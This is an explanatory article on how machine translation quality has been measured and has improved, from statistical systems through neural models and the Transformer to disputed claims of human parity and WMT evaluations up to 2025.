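At 75% accuracy, an editor has to make about six changes in a 24-word sentence. A reader can usually get the gist, but the text needs post-editing before anyone can publish it. Both translations about the committee would have met the first-year target, including the one that misstated the decision.

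Human judgements from the NIST evaluations were similar. For example, the 2005 translation that left out the Iranian foreign minister's boycott scored only 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy. An analyst could learn from it which people and countries the article was about, but not what had happened.

NIST also used some of the 2006 GALE texts in its own evaluation that year, with a single reference translation, which allows a rough comparison between accuracy and BLEU. BBN's system scored 21.7 BLEU on the Arabic newswire and 14.3 on the Chinese, while the team BBN led reached 75% accuracy for text in both languages. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the team probably drew on its partners' systems and the accuracy figures may cover other kinds of text. Even so, they suggest that the amount of editing differed much less between the languages than the BLEU scores did.

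Output of this quality was still useful where the alternative was no translation. AFCEA reported that the military was already using GALE systems in Baghdad and the Pacific when their accuracy was around 75%. Analysts there could use the output to decide which broadcasts and articles to send to a human translator.

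## The change to neural translation, 2014 to 2017

Neural systems proved much better than statistical ones at moving words a long way within a sentence. The first neural systems that could compete with statistical ones appeared in 2014, and Google began using one in its public translation service in 2016.

### The encoder and the decoder

Where a statistical system combines two separate estimates, a neural system estimates the probability of a translation directly, one word at a time:

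P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the source sentence and y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the translation. Each translated word depends on the source sentence and the translated words before it.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two networks to translate English into French. The encoder processes the source sentence word by word, updating a list of 8,000 numbers that represents the whole sentence after the last word. From this list, the decoder gives a probability to each of 80,000 French words. The program chooses a likely word and feeds it back into the decoder to get probabilities for the next word, repeating this until it reaches an end-of-sentence marker. Like a statistical system, it keeps only the most promising partial translations as it goes.

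In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the networks' 384 million settings to make the words of the human translations more probable. Sutskever and his colleagues trained the networks on 12 million sentence pairs for about ten days.

The fixed word list caused a problem with names. When a sentence mentioned Ulrich Hackenberg, a member of Audi's board, the system translated his name as "Ulrich UNK", for "unknown". Later systems split uncommon words into pieces. Google's 2016 system, for example, split "feud" into "fe" and "ud", so it could build words that were not on any list.

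### Attention

The encoder's final list of numbers has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck. Their model kept a separate list for each source word, and the decoder used all of these lists to choose each output word.

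This mechanism is called attention. A small network gives each source word t a score s_t for how relevant it is at that moment. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the source words' lists:

weight_t = exp(s_t) / (sum of exp(s) over all source words)

context = sum of (weight_t × list_t)

Suppose the system is translating *la casa verde* and has written "the". If the three Spanish words score 1, 2 and 4, their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The context then comes mostly from *verde*, which makes "green" likely. At the next step *casa* should score highest, so the system can put the words in English order without a separate reordering rule.

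The attention weights don't always fall where a person would expect. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared them with the matches found by a conventional word-matching program. In one German-to-English system, the highest weight fell on the matching word only 15% of the time, against at least 72% in five other translation directions, yet the system translated well. The list of numbers for each source word also contains information about the rest of the sentence, which may be why a poor match does little harm.

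### The Transformer

The networks described so far are recurrent, which means they process a sentence in order and can start each step only after finishing the previous one. In June 2017, a team mostly at Google published the Transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence.

The network first represents each word as a list of numbers that also encodes the word's position. In each layer, it calculates attention weights between that word and every word in the sentence, then updates the word's list with information from the words with high weights. After several layers, a verb's list can include information about its subject, however far away the subject is. The decoder does the same with the words it has already produced, and also uses attention to take information from the source sentence.

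A recurrent network has to carry information about a distant word through every step in between, whereas a Transformer connects the two words directly. The Transformer can also process all the words of a training sentence at once, which makes it practical to train on more text. But the neural systems in the comparisons described below were recurrent networks, so their improvements over phrase-based systems did not come from the Transformer.

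### Why word order and agreement improved

German often puts part of the verb at the end of a clause. In the sentence "in this experiment, individuals were shown hundreds of hours of YouTube videos", German needs *wurden* ("were") early and *gezeigt* ("shown") at the end. If a phrase-based system uses only the last few words as context, *wurden* may be too far back to affect its choice of verb. A neural decoder predicts each word from the source and all the earlier output, so it can still supply *gezeigt*. The same applies to agreement, where the correct ending may depend on a noun much earlier in the sentence.

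*Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a 2015 contest in translating TED talks from English to German. A phrase-based system put *gezeigt wurden* ("were shown") together in the middle of the sentence. The neural system put both words in the right place, and the professional assigned to correct its translation changed nothing in it.

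Bentivogli and colleagues compared the neural system with three phrase-based ones, using corrections that five professionals had made to 600 sentences from each system. The neural output needed 26% fewer edits than the best phrase-based output, measured against the closest of the five corrected versions. It had about half as many word-order errors, 70% fewer misplaced verbs, at least 19% fewer wrong word forms and at least 17% fewer wrong words. More training text cannot explain this result, because the neural system had less paired text than two of the phrase-based systems and, unlike all three, no additional German text.

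The neural system did little better at placing *nicht* ("not"), whose position depends on exactly what the speaker is denying. TED talks are also fairly easy to reorder, since translators have to follow the rhythm of the English captions. The study covers only one language pair, but *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) compared systems in nine translation directions and also found that neural output was more fluent, with better word order and more accurate word endings.

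### The first results, 2014 to 2016

In 2014, neural networks did not yet translate better than the best statistical systems. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used a network only to help a phrase-based system choose among its own candidates. Sutskever and colleagues translated with networks alone. Five networks working together scored 34.8 BLEU, against 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 30.6 for a single network. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes this result as matching the best non-neural systems, but the table in Sutskever and colleagues' paper lists a statistical system at 37.0.

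Bahdanau and colleagues also called their results comparable to the best phrase-based ones. Sutskever and colleagues report a BLEU score of 28.5 for that system on the whole test set, almost five points below the baseline. Words outside the system's vocabulary probably account for much of the gap.

Neural systems caught up in 2015. According to Bentivogli and colleagues, human raters at WMT that year ranked a neural entry from Montreal first for English to German, and third for German to English and for both directions between English and Czech. A few months later, Stanford's neural system won the TED contest by 5.3 BLEU points. At WMT in 2016, neural systems ranked above statistical ones in six of 12 language pairs, as Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues (2017) report in *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?*

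### Google's system and its human ratings

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, September 2016) described a recurrent network with attention, an eight-layer encoder and an eight-layer decoder. For internal tests, Google trained it on 100 to 1,000 times as much text as WMT provided.

Neural systems tended to leave out parts of the source, partly because they scored a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its words, which tended to favour shorter translations. Wu and colleagues corrected the scores for length and penalised candidates in which some source words had received too little attention weight. Together these changes raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on a development set.

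Google then asked people fluent in both languages to rate three translations of each sentence side by side, from 0 for complete nonsense to 6 for perfect. One translation came from Google's existing phrase-based system, one from the new system and one from bilingual humans. For each language pair, Google used 500 sentences picked at random from Wikipedia and news websites.

| | Old system | New system | Human | Published improvement | Reduction in distance from 6 |
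|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

Wu and colleagues summarised these results as a cut of roughly 60% in translation errors. The published percentages match the share of the gap between the old system and the human translations that the new system closed:

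improvement = (new − old) / (human − old)

For Chinese to English, that is (4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694), or 60%. The figure therefore doesn't come from counting errors, and it would be higher if the human translations had scored lower, because the gap would be smaller. The last column of the table instead measures how far each system fell short of a perfect 6, a shortfall that shrank by between 25% and 49%. The improvement was large by either measure, but a reader who took "60% fewer errors" literally would have overestimated it.

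The test was also fairly easy for the machine. The raters saw isolated sentences, which Wu and colleagues call relatively simplistic, and the researchers left harder cases and longer texts for later work. They warn that raters did not always understand a sentence taken out of context. In a similar test on WMT data, one source sentence was "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". Raters gave the old system's French translation a 6 and the human translation a 5, even though the old system's version had grammatical mistakes and changed the meaning.

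The new system translated "dog walker" as "dog sled" and received a score of 2. In another sentence, it wrote that recent events had "attracted" foreign investors, where the original had "unnerved". Both are fluent mistakes of the kind Bar-Hillel had warned about.

Google claimed only that its system approached the quality of average bilingual translators on some test sets. That standard is closer to amateur quality than to parity with professionals, which Microsoft researchers claimed for Chinese news in 2018.

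### Mixed results in practical use

Castilho and colleagues tested neural systems on three kinds of text that companies and public projects needed to translate. Neural translation was clearly worse than the systems it was compared with on two of them.

One study first tested the translation of product listings from English to German, with fewer than 24,000 training examples. Raters ranked the phrase-based translation first in 56% of cases, that of a neural system that could also use the product photograph in 25%, and that of a text-only neural system in the rest.

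Another test used chemical patents translated from Chinese to English. Two reviewers preferred the older system for 54% of 100 segments and the neural one for 39%. Omissions made up 37% of the neural system's errors, against 8% of the older system's. The older system was a commercial product that engineers had tuned for patents over several years, and it included some hand-written rules. The comparison therefore shows that a new neural system could lose to a mature, specialised one, but it is weaker evidence about which method was better.

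The largest study covered online courses translated from English into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian. Professional translators preferred the neural output in all four languages and rated it more fluent, though the differences in fluency were not statistically significant. Its adequacy scores were slightly higher in three languages and slightly lower in German.

The German results also show that a large BLEU gain may save little time. The neural system scored 61.2 and the phrase-based one 41.5, but post-editing took 72.8 seconds per segment with the neural system and 74.8 with the phrase-based one. Translators reported that neural errors were harder to find, so they may have lost some of the time they saved on typing. This doesn't contradict the 26% reduction in edits that Bentivogli and colleagues found, because they didn't measure time.

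### Small data, unfamiliar subjects and long sentences

Koehn and Knowles looked for conditions in which neural translation failed. They trained English-to-Spanish systems on increasing amounts of text and compared their BLEU scores.

| English words of paired text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural system began to translate better than the phrase-based one when both had about 15 million words of training text. When trained on the least text, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a fluent but unrelated Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination.

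Neural systems also did badly on kinds of text they had not been trained on. Koehn and Knowles gave several systems the German for "Look around you". The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which is useless, but a reader can see that it is wrong.

Neural translation handled rare words better than critics expected. When a neural and a phrase-based system had the same overall BLEU score, the neural system correctly translated 60% of the German words that were absent from the training text, compared with 53% for the phrase-based system. But the neural system dropped about 6% of the words examined, compared with 3.5% for the phrase-based system. It also made errors such as translating *einkesselte* ("surrounded") as "stabbed" in a sentence about police surrounding someone.

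The studies differ on long sentences. Bentivogli and colleagues found that the neural system was better at every sentence length, though its lead shrank beyond 35 words. In the tests by Koehn and Knowles, the phrase-based system was better on sentences of about 60 word pieces or more, and the neural system's translations were much too short for sentences of more than 80.

Later systems removed some of these weaknesses. Splitting words into pieces had largely solved the vocabulary problem by 2016. Sentence length no longer seems to be a serious obstacle, since many models at WMT 2025 could take whole documents as input. Omissions have become less distinctive of machine translation. In the error count by Läubli and colleagues, a strong neural system ranked between two professional translators on omissions.

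Translation systems still need training text, as the poor results for Maasai in 2025 show. Training on a wide range of text leaves fewer subjects completely unfamiliar to them. Fluent mistranslations have become rarer but still happen, as with the two nurses in the *Last Translation Benchmark*.

### Was the jump expected?

Researchers working on neural translation expected early on that it would improve. Sutskever and colleagues described their 2014 system as "relatively unoptimized", with "much room for improvement". They were right about the direction but gave no date or level of quality. In 2016, when neural systems had already won contests, Bentivogli and colleagues wrote that a neural era was "most likely" coming.

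There was also reason to doubt neural translation, which Wu and colleagues recall used to be less accurate than phrase-based translation, especially with the very large training sets used by the best public services. The comparisons by Bentivogli, Castilho, and Koehn and Knowles don't cite a forecast from 2012 or 2013, which would be good evidence that someone expected the change.

Experts still disagreed afterwards about how big the change was. In *The State of Neural Machine Translation (NMT)*, an undated article for a translation company, Koehn calls neural translation "not a drastic step beyond" statistical translation and doubts claims that near-human quality was close for everyone. The two methods are similar in that both learn probabilities from paired texts and search for a likely translation. But in the TED contest, the neural system made half as many word-order errors as the best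 phrase-based system.

Google Translate's users saw a more sudden change than researchers did. Google moved Chinese-to-English translation to its neural system in September 2016 and switched a group of major languages in November, so users of those languages saw the full change in quality in a single update. In research, the change took about two years. A neural system beat a phrase-based baseline in 2014, and neural systems ranked above statistical ones in half the WMT language pairs in 2016. BLEU scores rose over the same period. Someone who followed WMT could have expected Google's switch a year in advance, but people who judged progress by using Google Translate would have had little warning.

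## Claims of parity with human translators, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and 23 colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched professional translators on a standard set of news stories, a stronger claim than Google had made in 2016. They also released their translations and ratings, which two groups of researchers used the same year to show how much the result depended on the design of the test.

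### Microsoft's test

The Microsoft team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the machine and human translations. It added that a machine at parity would still make mistakes, and that the finding would apply only to the test set and human translations used.

The test set came from WMT in 2017 and had 2,001 Chinese sentences from news stories. Microsoft's best entry, Combo-6, pooled candidate translations from nine Transformer systems and picked the most promising one for each sentence. The team compared its output with three human translations. WMT had published one as its reference, and Microsoft ordered the other two from vendors, one translated from scratch and one post-edited from Google Translate's output.

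In each round, fifteen bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one translation, and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The sentences came in random order, so nobody judged a whole article. Microsoft discarded the ratings of workers who failed to mark down deliberately damaged translations.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
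| Combo-6 | 69.0 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Human, post-edited | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT in 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own reference translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between Combo-6 and the human translation made from scratch was not statistically significant, so Microsoft claimed parity. Combo-6 also scored significantly higher than the other two human versions. Microsoft could have compared the system with WMT's reference alone and claimed to beat humans, but the team knew that this reference contained errors.

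### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A significance test gives the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two translations were equally good. If that probability is above 5%, researchers usually report no significant difference. The translations may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to detect a real gap.

The number of ratings needed for each side is roughly

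n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the gap to be detected and s is the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 2,450 ratings for each side. A gap of 1 point would take four times as many.

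Microsoft's headline scores come from at least 1,827 ratings per translation. The team collected them in three rounds on the same sentences with nearly the same raters, so they contain less information than 1,827 independent ratings would. It also ran one round on each of three fresh samples, with a little over 600 ratings per translation, and the human translation from scratch scored 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points higher than Combo-6.

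None of these leads was statistically significant. But if the standard deviation was 25, a test of that size would detect a true gap of 2 points only about 29% of the time. For the sample with the 2.1-point lead, the 95% confidence interval would run from Combo-6 being 4.9 points worse to 0.7 points better. That range includes parity, but also a gap about three-quarters as large as the 6.7 points by which Combo-6 beat the previous year's best system.

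### Whole articles and single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience compare Combo-6's output with the human translation made from scratch. Four judged adequacy against the Chinese text, and four judged fluency from the English alone. They saw two unlabelled translations at a time, of either a whole article or a single sentence, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

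| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On adequacy, the translators had no significant preference when they judged single sentences (p = 0.24), which agrees with Microsoft's result. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. The difference between the two conditions is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01), but that calculation treats every judgement as independent, and there were very few raters.

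Readers could spot some mistakes only when they saw the whole article. Combo-6 translated each sentence separately, and in one story it gave an app called "WeChat Move the Car" three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". In their longer 2020 study, Läubli and colleagues describe an article in which it wrote "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who reads only the second English sentence can't know that the name is wrong.

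The preference for the fluency of human translations surprised the researchers, because fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural translation. One explanation they offer is that most of the adequacy raters were native Chinese speakers, who may have accepted literal translations more readily than native English speakers did.

### Text that was already a translation

About half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were originally written in English. WMT used one set of stories to test translation in both directions, so translators had put the English stories into Chinese, and Combo-6 translated them back into English.

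Toral and colleagues tested whether this mattered. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the human translation made from scratch against the output of Combo-6 and Google Translate, for 503 sentences from 49 articles. They saw the sentences in order, each with the sentences around it. The team converted the rankings into scores, and only the differences between the scores are meaningful.

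| Stories and raters | Human | Combo-6 | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written in English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |
| First written in Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| First written in Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| First written in Chinese, researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |

The human translation was significantly better than Combo-6's on stories first written in Chinese, while Combo-6 was slightly but not significantly ahead on stories that had been translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. In this test set, the stories first written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary, with a ratio of different words to total words 13% higher than in the translated stories.

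In the half of the test set originally written in English, the Chinese source text was also often clumsy, which may have made the human translation worse. One story began in English as "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover". The human translator, working from the Chinese version, wrote "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Combo-6 produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", and both professional raters preferred Combo-6's version.

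Toral and colleagues suspected that an inexperienced translator had produced such sentences, or that someone had carelessly post-edited machine output. Microsoft's BLEU scores are evidence against post-editing, at least from Google Translate. Google's output scored 47 against the version post-edited from it, but only 18 against the version translated from scratch.

They also split Microsoft's own ratings by the story's original language. On stories first written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translation about 5 points above Combo-6, a significant difference when the team analysed those stories alone. On the other stories, where the Chinese text was already a translation, Combo-6 was slightly ahead. Its score was over 6 points higher on these stories than on those first written in Chinese, while the human translation's score was only slightly higher. Microsoft's parity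 result therefore depended a lot on averaging two halves of the test set that favoured different translations.

This is hard to reconcile with the adequacy judgements of single sentences in the table by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk. They also used only stories first written in Chinese, but their raters showed no preference for the human version. Only two raters made those judgements, so individual taste could explain the difference.

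The evaluators' expertise also affected the results. On stories originally written in Chinese, the human translations led by 1.05 among the professionals and 0.38 among the researchers, and only the first lead was significant. Toral and colleagues think non-experts are more lenient with machines because they overlook subtle faults. But even the professionals agreed little with each other, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement (the researchers scored 0.13), so a test with two other professionals could easily produce a different result.

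### Which human, and who counts the errors

The result also changed when Läubli and colleagues compared Combo-6 with the second professional translation, whose editors had smoothed the English and lost some of the meaning. Judging whole articles, professional translators preferred the human version for adequacy in 50% of cases and the machine's in 41%, which is not a significant difference. For fluency, they preferred the human version in 61% of cases and the machine's in 18%.

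Error counts varied even more depending on who counted. Microsoft checked 500 of Combo-6's sentences and reported wrong words in 7.6% of them and missing words in 5.5%. A co-author of the 2020 study used almost the same categories on 150 sentences and found wrong words in 57% and missing words in 37%. The second sample contained only text originally written in Chinese, which is harder to translate, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold difference, so the two checkers must have had very different ideas of what counts as an error.

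Error counts are most useful when one person marks the human and machine versions together without knowing which is which. The 2020 count was done this way. Of its 150 sentences, 81 had at least one error in the human translation from scratch, and 118 had at least one in Combo-6's machine translation.

### English to Czech

At WMT in 2018, raters scored an English-to-Czech system significantly above the human reference translation. The organisers warned against treating this as proof of parity, partly because the raters had judged sentences without their context. The system's developers then ran a more demanding test, described in *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020).

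The evaluation used 53 news articles originally written in English. Raters scored each sentence from 0 to 10 with the surrounding text in view, without knowing which translation was human. The table gives the share of sentences on which the human translation and the machine translation each scored higher, and the rest were ties.

| | Professionals: machine / human | Non-professionals: machine / human |
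|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 49% / 33% | 52% / 26% |
| Fluency | 23% / 64% | 26% / 48% |
| Overall | 32% / 56% | 41% / 38% |

Professional translators found that the machine kept the meaning better, but they clearly preferred the human translations overall. The article's subtitle calls the system's quality "comparable to human professionals", which fits the non-professionals' overall scores better than the professionals'.

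The adequacy result is stronger evidence than Microsoft's, because the evaluation used original source text, context and professional raters. The way the agency translated may still partly explain it. Many of the human errors were additions, omissions or shifts of meaning, and a translator who moves a detail into the next sentence can be marked down for both an omission and an addition. For its 2019 evaluation, WMT told the agency not to add or remove information. Raters that year gave the human translation 91.2 and Popel's system 86.9. Those scores did not separate adequacy from fluency, so it is unclear whether the machine still had an advantage in adequacy.

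WMT's 2019 evaluation also included the system that had beaten the human reference in 2018, but the human translation was significantly better in 2019. Läubli and colleagues note that the gap in standardised scores was 11 to 22% when raters judged single sentences and 39% when they judged whole documents. Popel and colleagues found a likely reason in their own data, where 11.7% of the machine's sentences had context-related errors, compared with 5.2% of the human ones.

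Popel and colleagues also asked 15 people to judge whether each of 100 separate sentences had been translated by a human or a machine. Nine of them, including three professional translators, did not do significantly better than chance. In a parallel test with Google Translate, this was true of only one person out of 16. The comparison shows that the new system's sentences were much harder to recognise, but it has the same statistical problem as Microsoft's claim. The person who failed on Google Translate had judged 61% of the sentences correctly, so people counted as unable to tell the difference may have had some ability to do so.

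### English to German

WMT's 2019 evaluation led to a similar claim for English to German. Popel and colleagues cite it as evidence that a human reference is "not necessarily the upper bound of translation quality" in other languages too. By then WMT used only text first written in the source language and let raters see the document, so two of the main objections to Microsoft's test did not apply to it.

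The choice of raters remained a weakness. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* points out that evaluations such as WMT's relied on researchers and crowd workers and rarely on qualified translators. Toral re-examined the 2019 claims in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cites his paper to support the view that poor evaluation had led to erroneous claims of parity, but does not say whether these include the claim for English to German. It also reports a direct test of the raters' effect, using English-to-German translations from 2020.

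### MQM, and what professionals saw in 2020

Freitag and colleagues, all at Google, had professional translators mark every error in WMT's 2020 translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects. A rater highlights each error, names its type (such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style) and grades it as major, minor or neutral. Each grade has a weight:

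| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Whole segment too garbled to mark | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of the points for its errors, so lower is better. One wrong verb adds as many points as five slightly clumsy phrases or fifty stray quotation marks. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, which keeps long segments from having too much influence. The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error, but Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and found that 5 best balanced keeping the ranking stable with separating the systems.

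Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them rated each segment in the context of its document. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the method, the team also had crowd workers and a different set of professionals score the same translations from 0 to 6. The table includes every human translation and some of the leading machine translation systems.

| | WMT raters' rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
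|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
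| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |

WMT's raters had scored only one human translation from Chinese to English, and they ranked it last of nine. Professionals using MQM scored two and ranked both well above every machine. The human paraphrase in German rose from last of ten with WMT's raters to third with the professionals. Linguists had made it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, and Freitag and colleagues think inexperienced raters penalised it for not being literal.

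Much of the difference between the two columns of 0–6 scores came from the raters. Both groups used the same scale and had the same view of the document, but the crowd workers gave nearly everything about 5 and placed a machine first in Chinese to English, while the professionals rated every human version above every machine. The gap was clearer under MQM, where the best German machine translation had more than twice as many error points as either of the ordinary human translations.

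The human translations would rank ahead of the machine translations even if a major error counted no more than a minor one, instead of 5 points. In German, they had fewer points from both kinds of error. In Chinese to English, they had fewer major errors and about as many minor ones.

Even the better Chinese-to-English human translation had roughly one major error for every two segments. Human translators also added unsupported material more often than machines in both language pairs, and left out more in Chinese to English. Mistranslated words and phrases caused most of the machines' shortfall, so their remaining problem in 2020 was mostly accuracy. Popel's professional raters had found the opposite in Czech, rating the machine above the human translators on adequacy and below them on fluency. Differences between the languages or between the human translators could explain the conflicting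 results.

### How far the limits on the claims protect them

Microsoft's team wrote that "we do not claim that this result necessarily generalizes" to other languages and kinds of text. It also followed the accepted practice of the time, compared its system with more than one human translation, and published the data that others used to challenge its result. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk acknowledged this, and said their different result did not imply that Microsoft had made an error.

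This answers the charge that the team claimed to have solved translation, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism about source text. Half of the Chinese text in Microsoft's test had been translated from English, and on the other half Microsoft's own raters preferred the human translation. The result met the team's statistical definition of parity, but a reader of the abstract would naturally have taken it to apply to Chinese news as Chinese journalists write it.

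The criticisms also do not rule out parity on narrower material. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* describes a blind test on an insurance company's documents, using systems trained partly on the company's own texts. In-house translators corrected documents that mixed human and machine segments at random, believing it was all machine output. They changed 13% of human segments and 25% of machine segments in English, and 28% and 38% in French. In Italian they changed 27% of human segments and 20% of machine segments, but the difference was not significant. They were told not to correct style, so the test may have missed some of what human translators do better. Mixing the two sources could also make a consistent human translation look inconsistent.

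### What a sound test of parity needs

Läubli and colleagues made five recommendations in 2020:

1. Use professional translators as raters.
2. Have them judge documents, not separate sentences.
3. Measure fluency as well as adequacy.
4. Do not heavily edit the human translations for fluency.
5. Use texts first written in the source language.

The fourth is debatable. Revision by a second person is normal in professional work, and a client who wants to know whether a machine can replace an agency should compare it with the edited translation the agency delivers. But the stated standard should then include the editing. Popel and colleagues suggest using translations from several agencies, ideally at different prices, which would also show how much the human standard varies.

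The testers also need to show that the plausible range for the true gap lies within a margin they set in advance, so a small or noisy test makes parity harder to prove. With a margin of 2 points and a standard deviation of 25, they need about 2,700 independent ratings each for the human and machine translations to have an 80% chance of showing parity, even if the two are exactly equal in quality.

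Ratings of neighbouring sentences are not independent, nor are ratings by the same person, so the test should cover many documents and use several raters. Freitag and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of ratings, taking three consecutive sentences from each of many documents gave a more accurate ranking than taking longer stretches from fewer documents. They estimated that a reliable MQM ranking of their ten entries took about 950 ratings per entry for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Professional raters cost more than crowd workers, but the cost is not prohibitive. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk paid their translators an average of $189 each for 55 articles and 120 sentences, which comes to about $1,500 for eight translators.

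## How good machine translation is in 2026

WMT now follows most of the 2020 advice on testing whether machine translation matches human translation, but professional translators still rate only some of the language pairs, and this may affect which translations rank first.

### Where the human translation ranked, 2022 to 2024

Kim and colleagues collected the human reference translation's rank in the WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024 that used MQM.

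| Year and languages | Rank of human translation | Human segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30% |
| 2022, English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 41% |
| 2022, English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86% |
| 2023, English to German | 1 of 13 | 59% |
| 2023, Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30% |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 87% |
| 2024, English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 42% |
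| 2024, English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 19% |
| 2024, Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 32% |

Where the table gives two ranks, two human translations took part. A human translation came first in five of the six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but the best machine outscored the human translations in all three pairs in 2024. Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available.

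These ranks don't show how large the gaps were, or which entries were effectively tied. The English-to-Spanish translation came eighth in 2024, but 81% of its segments had no marked error, so the seven entries above it had little room to be better. WMT also evaluated 11 language pairs that year using a method that groups entries with no detectable difference in quality. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reports that the human translation was in the top group for seven of the 11 pairs.

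The quality of the human translations also varied. The one that came twelfth in 2023 had errors in 87% of its segments, so it was probably a poor translation. The English-to-Chinese one from 2022 had errors in nearly as large a share of its segments and still came first. That share combines the marks of three raters, which makes it more likely that at least one marked an error in a given segment, but the machine translations that year must also have been worse.

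### Results from 2025

The trend did not continue in 2025. WMT used MQM for two language pairs that year. The human translation came first in Japanese to Chinese and tied for first in English to Korean.

For the other pairs, WMT used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which a rater marks each error as minor or major before scoring the passage from 0 to 100. Unlike MQM raters, ESA raters decide how much the errors matter and don't have to name their types, which makes ESA cheaper.

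The organisers chose hard texts. For news, speech and social media, they used a program to predict from the source text alone how well machines would translate each document, and kept those with the lowest predicted quality. Raters then saw only the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. Scores on ordinary text would probably be higher, perhaps for the human translators too.

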